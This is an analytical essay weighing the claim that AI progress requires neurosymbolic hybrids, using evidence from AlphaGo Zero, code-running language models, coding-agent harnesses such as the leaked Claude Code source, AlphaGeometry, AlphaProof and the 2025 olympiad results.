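| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A language model, which reads and writes words |
| A symbolic program is in control and calls a network | AlphaGo, where a search program uses networks to judge positions |
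| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The CLEVR system |
| A symbolic program supplies what a network learns from | A 2019 network that learned integral calculus from problems generated with algebra software |
| Builders translate logical rules into a network's structure or training | Logic tensor networks, which lose marks in training for breaking the rules |
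| A network is in control and calls a symbolic program | A chatbot that looks up the distance from Chicago to Tokyo in Wolfram Alpha, a symbolic question-answering program |

The chatbot example dates from 2023, after the lecture.

Kautz's loosest type of hybrid includes every ordinary language model. If that type counted, GPT-2 would have been a hybrid, although Marcus used it as his main example of what AI lacked. The broad category did no harm in Kautz's work, because he was only sorting systems, but it would make the claim that further progress needs hybrids empty. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, defines symbolic methods more narrowly, as those "based on explicit symbol manipulation", so reading and writing words would not be enough to make a system a hybrid.

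### Three readings of the prediction

Kautz's types describe how the parts connect. The prediction depends more on where the symbol manipulation has to be and who has to put it there, and there are at least three ways to read it:

- On the strict reading, the model's own design must contain symbolic machinery that people built by hand. A network that succeeded without any would refute the prediction, whatever other software its developers used.
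- On the system reading, a successful system must include a symbolic program somewhere, whether in training, in use or in checking. Only a success without any such program would refute the prediction.
- On the functional reading, a successful system must manipulate symbols in some way, even if a network learned to do so by itself. To refute the prediction, someone would have to look inside a successful network and establish that it does nothing of the kind.

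Taken literally, the system reading cannot be wrong, because every neural network runs on software that manipulates symbols. It could be wrong only if that software doesn't count as the symbolic part. Even then it is easy to satisfy, because programmers use databases, calculators and automatic checks wherever they help.

Marcus's writing supports different readings at different times. In 2018 he wanted more work on "integrating microprocessor-like operations into neural networks". A microprocessor has a fixed set of built-in instructions, such as adding and comparing, that work on any numbers. His examples included experimental networks with a separate memory or a built-in program interpreter. This proposal is close to the strict reading, but he wrote only that such work "could be extremely valuable", not that AI would fail without it.

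By 2020 Marcus was making a stronger claim with a looser definition. He wanted to bring together deep learning and symbol manipulation, "or something like them". As worded, this allows a substitute for either one, though in his footnote to the phrase he expressed doubt only about deep learning.

The same paper contains his clearest account of what would prove him wrong. He warned that a designer could build a symbol manipulator without realising it, and that the only way to find out was to compare the network's components with variables, bindings and operations. He wrote that it would be a victory for both symbols and neural networks if a successful network's parts matched these perfectly, and "a defeat for symbol-manipulation" if none of them did. His "own strong bet" was that any robust system would have some way to bind and operate on variables.

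This functional reading allows a wide range of partial matches. Attention is one example, since Goyal and Bengio called it variable binding but thought it lacked definite types and choices. Marcus quoted a bet by Bengio that deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from classical AI. If such a network succeeded, Marcus and Bengio might both reasonably say they had been right.

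In 2022 Marcus rejected the strict reading. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued in Noema that networks could learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" and accused them of defining hybrids too narrowly, as networks with a hard-coded symbolic module on top, or with a symbolic part that back-propagation cannot pass through. Back-propagation does pass through the CLEVR system's hand-written executor, which supports his objection to the second definition.

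This did not make every network a hybrid. In the same essay, Marcus said that current deep-learning systems neither start with symbol manipulation nor reliably acquire it. A network that became robust without ever learning to manipulate symbols would therefore still contradict his claim.

In their 2026 paper, Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church", and a footnote leaves open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. But they suggest that language models' trouble with slight variations on familiar problems makes a logical solver "distinct from the LLM machinery" unavoidable. This claim is riskier than the one from 2022 because a network that learned to reason reliably on its own would refute it. In 2022, Marcus could have called the same network a learned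 hybrid.

### AlphaGo with and without search

Marcus called AlphaGo a hybrid in 2020 and 2022 because it combined neural networks with tree search. DeepMind tested how much the search mattered in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position *s* and produces a probability *P* for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these to explore possible continuations. At each position it follows the move *a* with the highest value of:

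*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where *U*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through that move, and *N* is the number of times it has tried the move. *U* is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. Before scaling, a move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried three times gets a bonus of 0.1, while an untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.2. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates *Q* for every move along the way. In the main training experiment, the program repeated this 1,600 times for each move it played, then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

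The search is symbol manipulation in Marcus's sense because the same formula applies to any position and any move. People wrote the formula and the rules of Go by hand, but they included no advice on strategy.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared AlphaGo Zero with its own network playing alone. The network simply chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning:

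| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowered the Elo rating by 2,130 points, but whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. The network alone was far weaker than the program that beat Lee Sedol, so this design needed search to beat the best players. But it was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

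The experiment removed search only during play. In training, the network had learned to imitate the moves the search favoured, so it had benefited from the symbolic program. Similarly, in 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer to play online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching during games, but its training data came from Stockfish, a program that searches.

Search was also not the main source of improvement from one AlphaGo version to the next. AlphaGo Zero's search was simpler than its predecessors'. When Silver and colleagues kept this search fixed and varied the network, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo supports the claim that an excellent system can depend on a symbolic part, but it gives much less support to the idea that further progress requires adding more symbols.

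### AlphaFold 2 and built-in geometry

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Marcus wrote in Nautilus that it was a hybrid because it included "carefully constructed symbolic ways of representing" the structure of molecules. Belle and Marcus more cautiously describe its built-in geometry and other constraints as "very much in the spirit" of neurosymbolic modelling, though they note that AlphaFold is differentiable, meaning that back-propagation can pass through it.

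Much of this geometry consists of assumptions about space. AlphaFold 2 represents each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. When it updates its information about two amino acids, it also uses its information about how each relates to a third, because the three distances between them have to form a possible triangle. These assumptions are valuable priors, but nobody wrote rules for how proteins fold.

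If such priors are enough to make a system a hybrid, convolution seems to be enough too. Marcus listed convolution and AlphaFold 2 together as evidence that "a little built-in symbolism can go a long way". But the network that made deep learning famous in 2012 used convolution, so by this definition it was also a hybrid. It would then make little sense to complain that deep learning had tried to do without symbols.

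AlphaFold 2 meets the system reading because conventional software searches genetic databases for related proteins before the network starts. AlphaFold 3 (2024) provides something like an ablation of the built-in geometry. It kept the triangles but dropped the rigid bodies and predicted atom coordinates directly, without becoming less accurate overall. At least some of the built-in geometry was therefore useful but not necessary.

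### Necessary for what?

Predictions have differed as much over what hybrids are needed for as over what counts as a hybrid. The easiest version to refute is that AI needs hybrids for any further progress. LeCun and Browning attributed a similar view to Marcus, who denied it. He thought deep learning alone was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning. Yet Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary for progress". Taken literally, this would conflict with improvements that Marcus accepted, such as those from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Their reason is that reliable answers require models of the world, so they probably meant progress towards reliability.

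In 2020, Marcus also made reliability the goal when he contrasted robust intelligence with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that seem very similar. One of his examples was an image classifier that recognised school buses in general but not one lying on its side on a snowy road. His standard of comparison was an ordinary adult, so researchers could test for robustness by taking problems that a model and a group of adults both get right, changing details that should not matter, and counting how often each then goes wrong.

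Showing that a system is reliable takes many trials. Even a perfect score on 1,000 randomly chosen problems shows only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Still, the claim becomes testable once both sides agree on a set of tasks and a threshold.

The 2018 prediction was about reaching general intelligence, while Marcus's 2022 case for hybrids in Nautilus was about reaching both AGI and trustworthy AI. Until people agree that someone has built AGI, no system can directly refute the claim that AGI needs a hybrid, and no existing hybrid can confirm it. Current systems provide only indirect evidence. For instance, if a network learns to do what critics thought required built-in rules, there is less reason to expect AGI to need such rules.

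### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

Suppose both sides agree on a goal, and a company reaches it with a neural network that has no hand-built symbolic parts. During training, an ordinary program marked the network's answers. The percentages below are invented, apart from those in the last row, which follow from the others:

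| | Strict reading | System reading |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the result | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of the result if the claim is true | 2% | 50% |
| Probability of the result if the claim is false | 50% | 45% |
| Belief after the result | 4% | 53% |

If the strict claim were true, this result should be impossible, but the 2% allows for a mistake about what the system contains. Such mistakes are easy to make. Marcus noted that OpenAI never used the words "hybrid" or "symbolic" in its paper on the Rubik's cube robot, although a symbolic algorithm solved the cube. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 0.02 ÷ 0.5 gives odds of 0.04, which lowers belief in the claim to about 4%.

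Under the system reading, the two probabilities are almost the same. Developers would probably use a program to mark answers even if they could manage without one, because it is cheap and accurate. The odds are therefore multiplied by only 0.5 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.11. One person can call the result a refutation and another a mild vindication without either making an arithmetic mistake.

On the functional reading, the result should change little until someone has examined the network and found out whether it learned to manipulate symbols.

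A success with no symbolic program in training, use or checking would be evidence against the system reading. Suppose such a success has a 1% chance of happening if that reading is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Seeing one would then lower someone's belief in the reading from 50% to about 17%. Such a success is unlikely either way, because developers have little reason to avoid ordinary software.

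Starting at 50% also makes the system reading look like a bolder prediction than it was. By 2020, Google Search, AlphaGo and the Rubik's cube robot all included symbolic programs, so a well-informed person might have started at 95%. The company's success would have raised that to only 95.5%. That person would probably have been right, but only because nearly any large piece of software would have fitted the claim.

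## Does a language model that runs code count as a hybrid?

Under the system reading, a language model counts as a hybrid if any part of the system is a symbolic program, so one that runs code plainly qualifies. Whether this vindicates the people who predicted hybrids depends on how much of the model's success comes from the program and whether they had this kind of hybrid in mind.

### How a model runs code

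A language model only produces text, so another program has to run any code it writes. Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 48,617 by 90,253:

1. The model's input includes a description of the tools it can use. One of these might be an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python.
2. The model writes a request in an agreed format. Here the request contains the one-line program `print(48617 * 90253)`.
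3. The software around the model, known as the harness, recognises the request and passes the code to the interpreter, which computes 4,387,830,101.
4. The harness adds this result to the model's input as text, and the model continues writing. It can give the answer, or write another program if something went wrong.

The interpreter manipulates symbols in exactly Marcus's sense, so longer numbers cause no special difficulty. The network has to recognize that the question requires multiplication and copy the digits correctly, because the interpreter will run the program even if it is wrong.

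### From calculators to coding agents

Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced program-aided language models, or PAL, in 2022. Their prompts included example problems worked out in Python, so that the model would write its own working in Python and an interpreter would compute the answer. Scientific American compares this to a person consulting a calculator. On a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's model Codex scored about 66% when it wrote its working in words and 72% with PAL. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, the scores fell to about 23% in words and 61% with PAL. The model could still set up many of the problems, but it got the sums wrong without the interpreter.

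In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model, Toolformer, to call tools without being told where. The model first inserted possible calls, for instance to a calculator, into ordinary text. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if:

*L*(without the result) − *L*(with the result) ≥ τ

*L* measures how badly the model predicts the next words, and τ is a fixed threshold. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in. Toolformer scored 40.4% on one set of word problems, and 14.8% with its tools switched off.

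In 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter, a feature it called Code Interpreter. It later used reinforcement learning to teach o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, when to use tools as well as how to use them.

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. Coding agents repeat the same loop many times. An agent might search a company's code for the cause of a bug, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a complete loop in 18 lines of code. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents share the same basic loop, including OpenAI's Codex (a later product than the 2021 model of the same name) and Anthropic's Claude Code.

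### Marcus's case from o3 and Grok 4

In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus said he had been proved right. He argued partly from definitions, saying that a Python interpreter is a symbolic system, so a language model that calls one is a hybrid. He quoted the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who thought this was obvious and called the definitions "universally accepted". Marcus also recalled a 2018 talk to a G7 audience in which Hinton said that recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside", and wrote that Code Interpreter literally does put programs inside.

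This is a fair point against Hinton, who had advised against hybrids in general, but a weaker one against people who only expected networks to keep improving, since they had no reason to object to a network using a calculator.

Marcus also argued that the symbolic part made a large difference. He reported that ChatGPT, apparently without using code, had filled in a crossword grid and listed one of the answers as "REACT" when the letters in the grid spelled "RCRCT". With code, o3 quickly produced valid grids. His main evidence was a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4, with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many subjects. Marcus took the chart to show that training with more computation was bringing diminishing returns and that adding tools "dramatically improves performance".

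He did not think tools were enough. He expected AI to need "far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide", and pointed out that the network still writes the code and can get it badly wrong when a problem is unlike its training examples.

### What happens without the tools

Comparing a model's scores with and without tools is a form of ablation. Developers have reported these results, in per cent, for Humanity's Last Exam and for the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with 30 problems:

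| Model | Last Exam, no tools | Last Exam, tools | AIME, no tools | AIME, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3 | 24.9 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4 | 38.6 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 37.5 | 45.8 | 95.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 34.5 | 45.5 | 100 | – |

Grok 4 gained more points from tools on the Last Exam (13.2) than on the AIME (7.1), but it had far more room to improve there. A better measure is the share of failures that the tools removed:

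(score with tools − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

Tools cut Grok 4's errors by 86% on the AIME but by only 18% on Humanity's Last Exam. For o3, the reductions were 86% and 6%. Tools therefore did not help with most of the Last Exam questions that these models got wrong without them.

The Last Exam results also don't isolate the effect of code, because the models could search the web too. Looking up an obscure fact has little to do with the argument that networks cannot apply general rules.

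The AIME results isolate the effect of Python, but Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, advises readers to disregard them. The problems are meant for people working by hand, and some become easy with a computer. One is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*), each from 1 to 729, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, and a short program can check them all. Without code, a solver has to find a pattern in the remainders. In the independent tests that Epoch AI used, the models had between them solved 101 of the 105 problems in three sets of competition questions, but none had solved this one.

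Epoch AI questions whether the test is a fair measure of mathematical skill. The example is still useful in the dispute over hybrids because it shows that an interpreter helps most with long, exact calculations that are easy to describe. An interpreter helps much less with another 2025 AIME problem, about where a rotated parabola crosses the original. All the leading models could already solve that one reliably with ordinary algebra.

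On the AIME, the gap between models with and without a code interpreter had closed by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 answered every problem correctly without tools. The gap might reappear in a harder competition. The newest models can now also often multiply long numbers by writing out the steps instead of running code.

The gap between scores with and without tools has not clearly narrowed on the Last Exam. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them, almost the same gap as Grok 4's. But Opus 4.6 without tools scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had with them seven months earlier. Marcus was right that tools raise scores, but the chart was a poor guide to how much further models could improve without them. Developers also trained later models differently, so their progress doesn't show that scaling alone would have been enough.

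As with AlphaGo Zero, removing the symbolic part during a test doesn't undo what the network may have learned from it in training.

### The leaked source of Claude Code

Marcus made a stronger claim in April 2026, after Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program it had released in February 2025 (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the leak happened on 31 March and contained about half a million lines. The leak included the harness but not the weights of the model, Claude.

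Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, wrote that the leak proved Claude Code was not a pure language model. He said it had at its centre a "3,167 line kernel called print.ts", which did pattern matching with a huge set of IF-THEN rules, in the style of classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was "neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

Marcus's figures are right, but his description of the code is mostly wrong. A developer who posts as mohsen1 on the forum Hacker News found that the 3,167 lines are a single function, `runHeadlessStreaming`, in a file of 5,594 lines. The function has about 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting, as Marcus said. But the branches handle tasks such as responding to keyboard interruptions, dealing with rate limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, installing plugins and switching models. Most of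 this is routine work that any large program might need, and little of it resembles rules for reasoning about the world.

The function isn't the centre of Claude Code either. "Headless" means without a user interface, and Anthropic's documentation explains that the `--print` option runs Claude Code this way, for example from another program. *Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the source, shows that the ordinary interactive mode takes a different route. Both lead to a 1,729-line file called `query.ts`, which contains the actual loop. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) describes what happens in each round:

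1. The harness shortens the conversation if it has become too long.
2. It sends the conversation to the model.
3. If the call fails, it tries a series of remedies, starting with the cheapest.
4. If the model has finished, the harness may check its work. A user can require it to continue until certain tests pass, for instance.
5. If the model has asked for tools, the harness runs them.
6. It adds the results to the conversation and starts again.

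This loop is symbolic code, and some of its rules can override the model. For example, it can stop a model that keeps going but produces very little new text. According to alex000kim (2026), who read the source code on the day of the leak, the harness also runs every shell command through 23 numbered security checks. The source code does contain a clear pattern matcher, a short expression that looks for swear words to detect frustrated users, but it isn't central to writing software.

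Anthropic used English in at least one part of Claude Code where a designer of classical AI might have written rules. Claude Code can have one copy of the model direct several others. As alex000kim found, it coordinates them through a prompt, with instructions such as "Do not rubber-stamp weak work". Claude Code can also shorten a long conversation by prompting the model for a summary.

The size of the harness is a poor guide to its importance. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports an estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is "AI decision logic", while the other 98.4% handles safety, tools, memory and similar tasks. The model is not part of the codebase, so this does not mean that Claude Code is almost entirely symbolic. The estimate compares two parts of the harness and leaves out the network that writes the code. Many of the 486 branches may also reflect untidy programming.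 mohsen1 thought the function should have been at least eight to ten separate modules, and Marcus himself called the symbolic part "a mess".

### How much does the harness matter?

Much smaller harnesses provide a better test of Marcus's claim. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and one tool, which runs shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues write that its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the results come from different models and dates.

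The SWE-bench researchers have also tested many models with this small harness. It solved about 22% of the problems with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and about 74% with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The harness, which is the symbolic part, stayed almost the same, so the model and its training account for nearly all the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, although better training may have contributed more to the improvement than scale did.

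Harness design still makes some difference. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues started with a similarly basic harness and let an automated system improve it. The improved harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and an ablation traced the gains to better tools, long-term memory and the code that connects the parts. Even Mini-SWE-Agent has a shell, and real software work would be very difficult for a model that could not open files or run tests.

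A programmer needs a computer too, but nobody concludes from this that part of the programmer's reasoning takes place inside the compiler. This is the best reason for thinking that we can learn little from a harness about how a model works out what to do. Course notes from the University of Virginia make the same distinction: "The harness is not the agent." They advise programmers to build a good environment for the model and not to second-guess it with elaborate decision trees.

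A related objection is that the network directs the work, since it chooses when to use a tool, writes the program and interprets the result. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) distinguishes coding systems by what controls the sequence of steps. In nine of the systems it lists, including Codex and Mini-SWE-Agent, the language model selects the tools and controls the exploration. In two others, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, an ordinary program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. Agentless was competitive with model-driven agents on an easier version of SWE-bench, so giving the model control was not always an advantage. Since then, however, nearly all of the most widely used coding agents have adopted the model-driven design.

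Critics also point out that language models could write code by 2021. That year OpenAI's original Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at its first attempt, whereas GPT-3 solved none. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. It wrote its programs without an interpreter, and OpenAI ran them afterwards to test them. The ability to write code, which Claude Code depends on, therefore came from training a neural network, before anyone put it in a loop with tools. This means Marcus can't credit the symbolic part with the whole advance, although the loop may still be important.

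Marcus replies that he never wanted to get rid of neural networks. In 2018 he called deep learning "one tool among many" and compared it to a power screwdriver, saying that we also need hammers and pliers. When someone asked him in 2026 why he considered it a failure that AI companies now used harnesses and symbolic tools, he answered, "I don't!" He sees their use as a success for the approach he had recommended all along.

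The record supports Marcus on this, but it is less clear that he predicted this particular combination. Coding agents mostly don't use the built-in operations he proposed in 2018 or the large stores of explicit knowledge he wanted in 2020. Marcus accepts that much is missing, and he called the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

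### AlphaEvolve

The symbolic part has a larger role in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that can run and score any candidate. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new versions, and another part of the system puts the most promising ones into later prompts.

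One of AlphaEvolve's results was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. The candidates were programs that searched for such methods, and the evaluator measured how few multiplications each program's method needed.

DeepMind's researchers found that results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when they used only a small language model, so both the evolutionary loop and the quality of the network mattered. Without the evaluator, the loop would have no way to distinguish good candidates from bad ones, so this design depends on a symbolic program more clearly than Claude Code depends on `print.ts`.

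However, the evaluator only measures success, and the language model supplies the ideas for solving the problem. This is close to the search and learning that Sutton recommended. He told Nature in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". AlphaEvolve's evaluator is symbolic and somebody has to write it, but it doesn't limit the system to human ideas about the solution. The same is true of a Python interpreter, which can run any program a model writes.

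The method also works only where a program can score the candidates, for example by counting multiplications. No simple program can tell whether a history essay is insightful. Proof assistants allow something similar in mathematics because they can check whether each step of a proof follows.

### What kind of hybrid this is

These systems clearly count as hybrids under the system reading. In AlphaEvolve and coding agents, the symbolic program also contributes substantially to the results. But the need for an interpreter to run code, or an evaluator to compare algorithms, comes partly from the task itself. The AIME scores show that a model can solve problems without a tool that once seemed necessary for them.

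Language models that run code don't support the strict reading, because the interpreter is outside the network and the models' published designs have no hand-built part for manipulating symbols. Marcus wrote in 2025 that companies were "innately building in" the ability to run code "rather than learning it". That is true of the interpreter, which programmers wrote, but Toolformer and o3 learned from training when to call their tools.

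Even the harness is no longer written entirely by people. *The Snake That Ate Itself* reports that Boris Cherny, Anthropic's lead engineer for Claude Code, said in March 2026 that Claude Code was writing 100% of its own code. Anthropic has not explained how it measures this, but if the figure is roughly right, a neural network wrote much of the symbolic code that Marcus admired in the leak.

That makes the functional reading harder to dismiss. To write a program that works for any input, a model has to produce variables, operations and the right connections between them. But a working program doesn't show whether the model manipulated symbols internally or, as Marcus suspects, adapted patterns from the enormous amount of code in its training data.

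## What do the theorem-proving systems show?

Mathematics comes closer than any other field to a controlled comparison of hybrids and text-only models, because both have attempted the same problems. A mathematician can find a proof using only words and formulas, whereas a coding agent needs something to run its code. If hybrids were much better than text-only models at finding proofs, that would be good evidence for the prediction.

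Many of the hybrids use Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks whether each step of a formal proof follows. Developers can use Lean to score a network's attempts during training, to give feedback on individual steps while the network searches for a proof, or to check an existing proof. Companies often report only the last use, which makes recent results hard to interpret.

### AlphaGeometry

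Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University presented AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a deduction engine, an ordinary program that applies the rules of geometry. The language model has about 150 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

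Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine applies all its rules to the known facts, then to the new facts, until nothing more follows. It also turns facts about angles, ratios and lengths into linear equations and solves them.
2. If the engine has not reached the conclusion, the network suggests a new point. Here it might suggest D, the midpoint of BC.
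3. The engine starts again with the larger figure. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides: AB and AC, BD and CD, and the side AD that they share. Their angles must therefore match, including those at B and C.
4. If the engine is still stuck, the network suggests another point, and so on.

The engine's rules only determine what follows from a figure, not which of the infinitely many possible points would help. The network's only role is to choose a point.

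The network learned to do this from the engine's output. The researchers generated random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used a point that the theorem's statement did not mention, and the network learned to suggest such points. Without any human-written proofs, the process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an extra point.

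Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems and compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in words | 0 |
| Engine without the equation solver | 7 |
| Full engine, no new points | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
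| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

The system solved 11 fewer problems without its network, and 7 fewer when hand-written rules chose the points instead. It depended even more on its symbolic engine, because the network only suggested points and could not have proved anything alone. The system still solved 21 problems when its network was trained on a fifth of the data.

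GPT-4's score of zero in olympiad geometry is weak evidence about what later networks, including text-only ones, could learn, because GPT-4 was a general-purpose model from 2023.

### Geometry without a network

Other researchers soon found that symbolic programs could do nearly as well on their own. In April 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues retested a method that Wu Wen-tsun had published in 1978. It translates a figure into polynomial equations and manipulates them until they yield the conclusion. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, but Sinha's group solved 15 with it, and 21 when they combined it with a deduction engine. Their system ran on an ordinary laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. It solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

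In late 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues introduced HAGeo, which chooses new points using hand-written rules of thumb instead of a neural network. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, three more than AlphaGeometry. They found that even adding points at random brought their engine to about the level of a human silver medallist.

A purely symbolic program did better than AlphaGeometry on the same test, so AlphaGeometry's success didn't show that olympiad geometry requires a hybrid. Geometry suits symbolic programs unusually well because a small set of rules covers much of it. The test also favoured them, because people had translated the problems into the engine's language and left out those it could not express.

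### AlphaProof

Most areas of mathematics have no engine that can list everything that follows from a few facts, so DeepMind built a different hybrid for algebra and number theory. It announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the details in Nature in November 2025.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, one step at a time. To prove that the sum of two even numbers *a* and *b* is even, it could proceed like this:

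1. The network proposes writing *a* as *k* + *k*. Lean accepts this, because it is what "even" means, and adds the equation to the known facts.
2. The network does the same for *b*, as *m* + *m*.
3. It proposes *k* + *m* as the number that, doubled, gives *a* + *b*. Lean reports what remains to be proved, that *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).
4. The network calls one of Lean's arithmetic routines, which finishes the proof.

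If the network had generated *k* alone in the third step, Lean would have left an equation that is usually false, and the arithmetic routine would have failed. AlphaProof tries many possible steps and explores the most promising ones in a search like AlphaGo Zero's. The network generates the steps and estimates how many more each approach will need.

During training, AlphaProof attempted about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. It learned by reinforcement learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. Each proof step earned a reward of −1, which taught the network to prefer shorter proofs. Translation errors mattered less than one might expect, because even a mistranslated problem is usually a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

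At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. For the harder ones, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before it found a proof. It solved three problems, including one that only five students solved, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. However, AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem, while students work for two sessions of four and a half hours.

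Marcus calls AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry neurosymbolic, and few people would disagree. In AlphaProof, Lean marked the training attempts, guided the search and guaranteed that the final proofs were correct. Someone who looked only at the 2024 results could reasonably have concluded that a gold medal would need a better hybrid.

### The 2025 olympiad

A year later, two companies reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini called Deep Think instead of AlphaProof. Both models worked within the students' time limits, and neither needed anyone to translate the problems into a formal language. The olympiad's own graders marked Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

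Several companies also entered systems that used Lean, so 2025 provides a direct comparison on the same six problems:

| System | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | In English | 5 problems, 35 points |
| Gemini Deep Think | In English | 5 problems, 35 points |
| Aristotle, from the company Harmonic | In Lean, with a separate geometry solver | 5 problems |
| Seed-Prover, from ByteDance | In Lean, with a separate geometry solver | 4 problems and part of another in three days, 30 points; a fifth problem later |

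None of the four solved the sixth problem, which asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a large grid except for exactly one square in every row and column. The hybrids therefore solved no more problems than the other systems, but Lean could check their formal proofs without a human grader.

The comparison is less controlled than it looks in the table. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao warned that July that olympiad scores depend heavily on the conditions. Students who would not normally win a bronze medal might win gold, he said, if their team leader gave them several days, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let them use proof assistants, or submitted only the best of many attempts. The companies chose their own conditions and did not publish how much computation they used.

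Even so, the 2025 results refute one version of the prediction, because they show that a model can reach gold-medal standard without using a proof assistant as it works. Text-only models also solved that year's geometry problem, so the deduction engine seems useful but not necessary for olympiad geometry.

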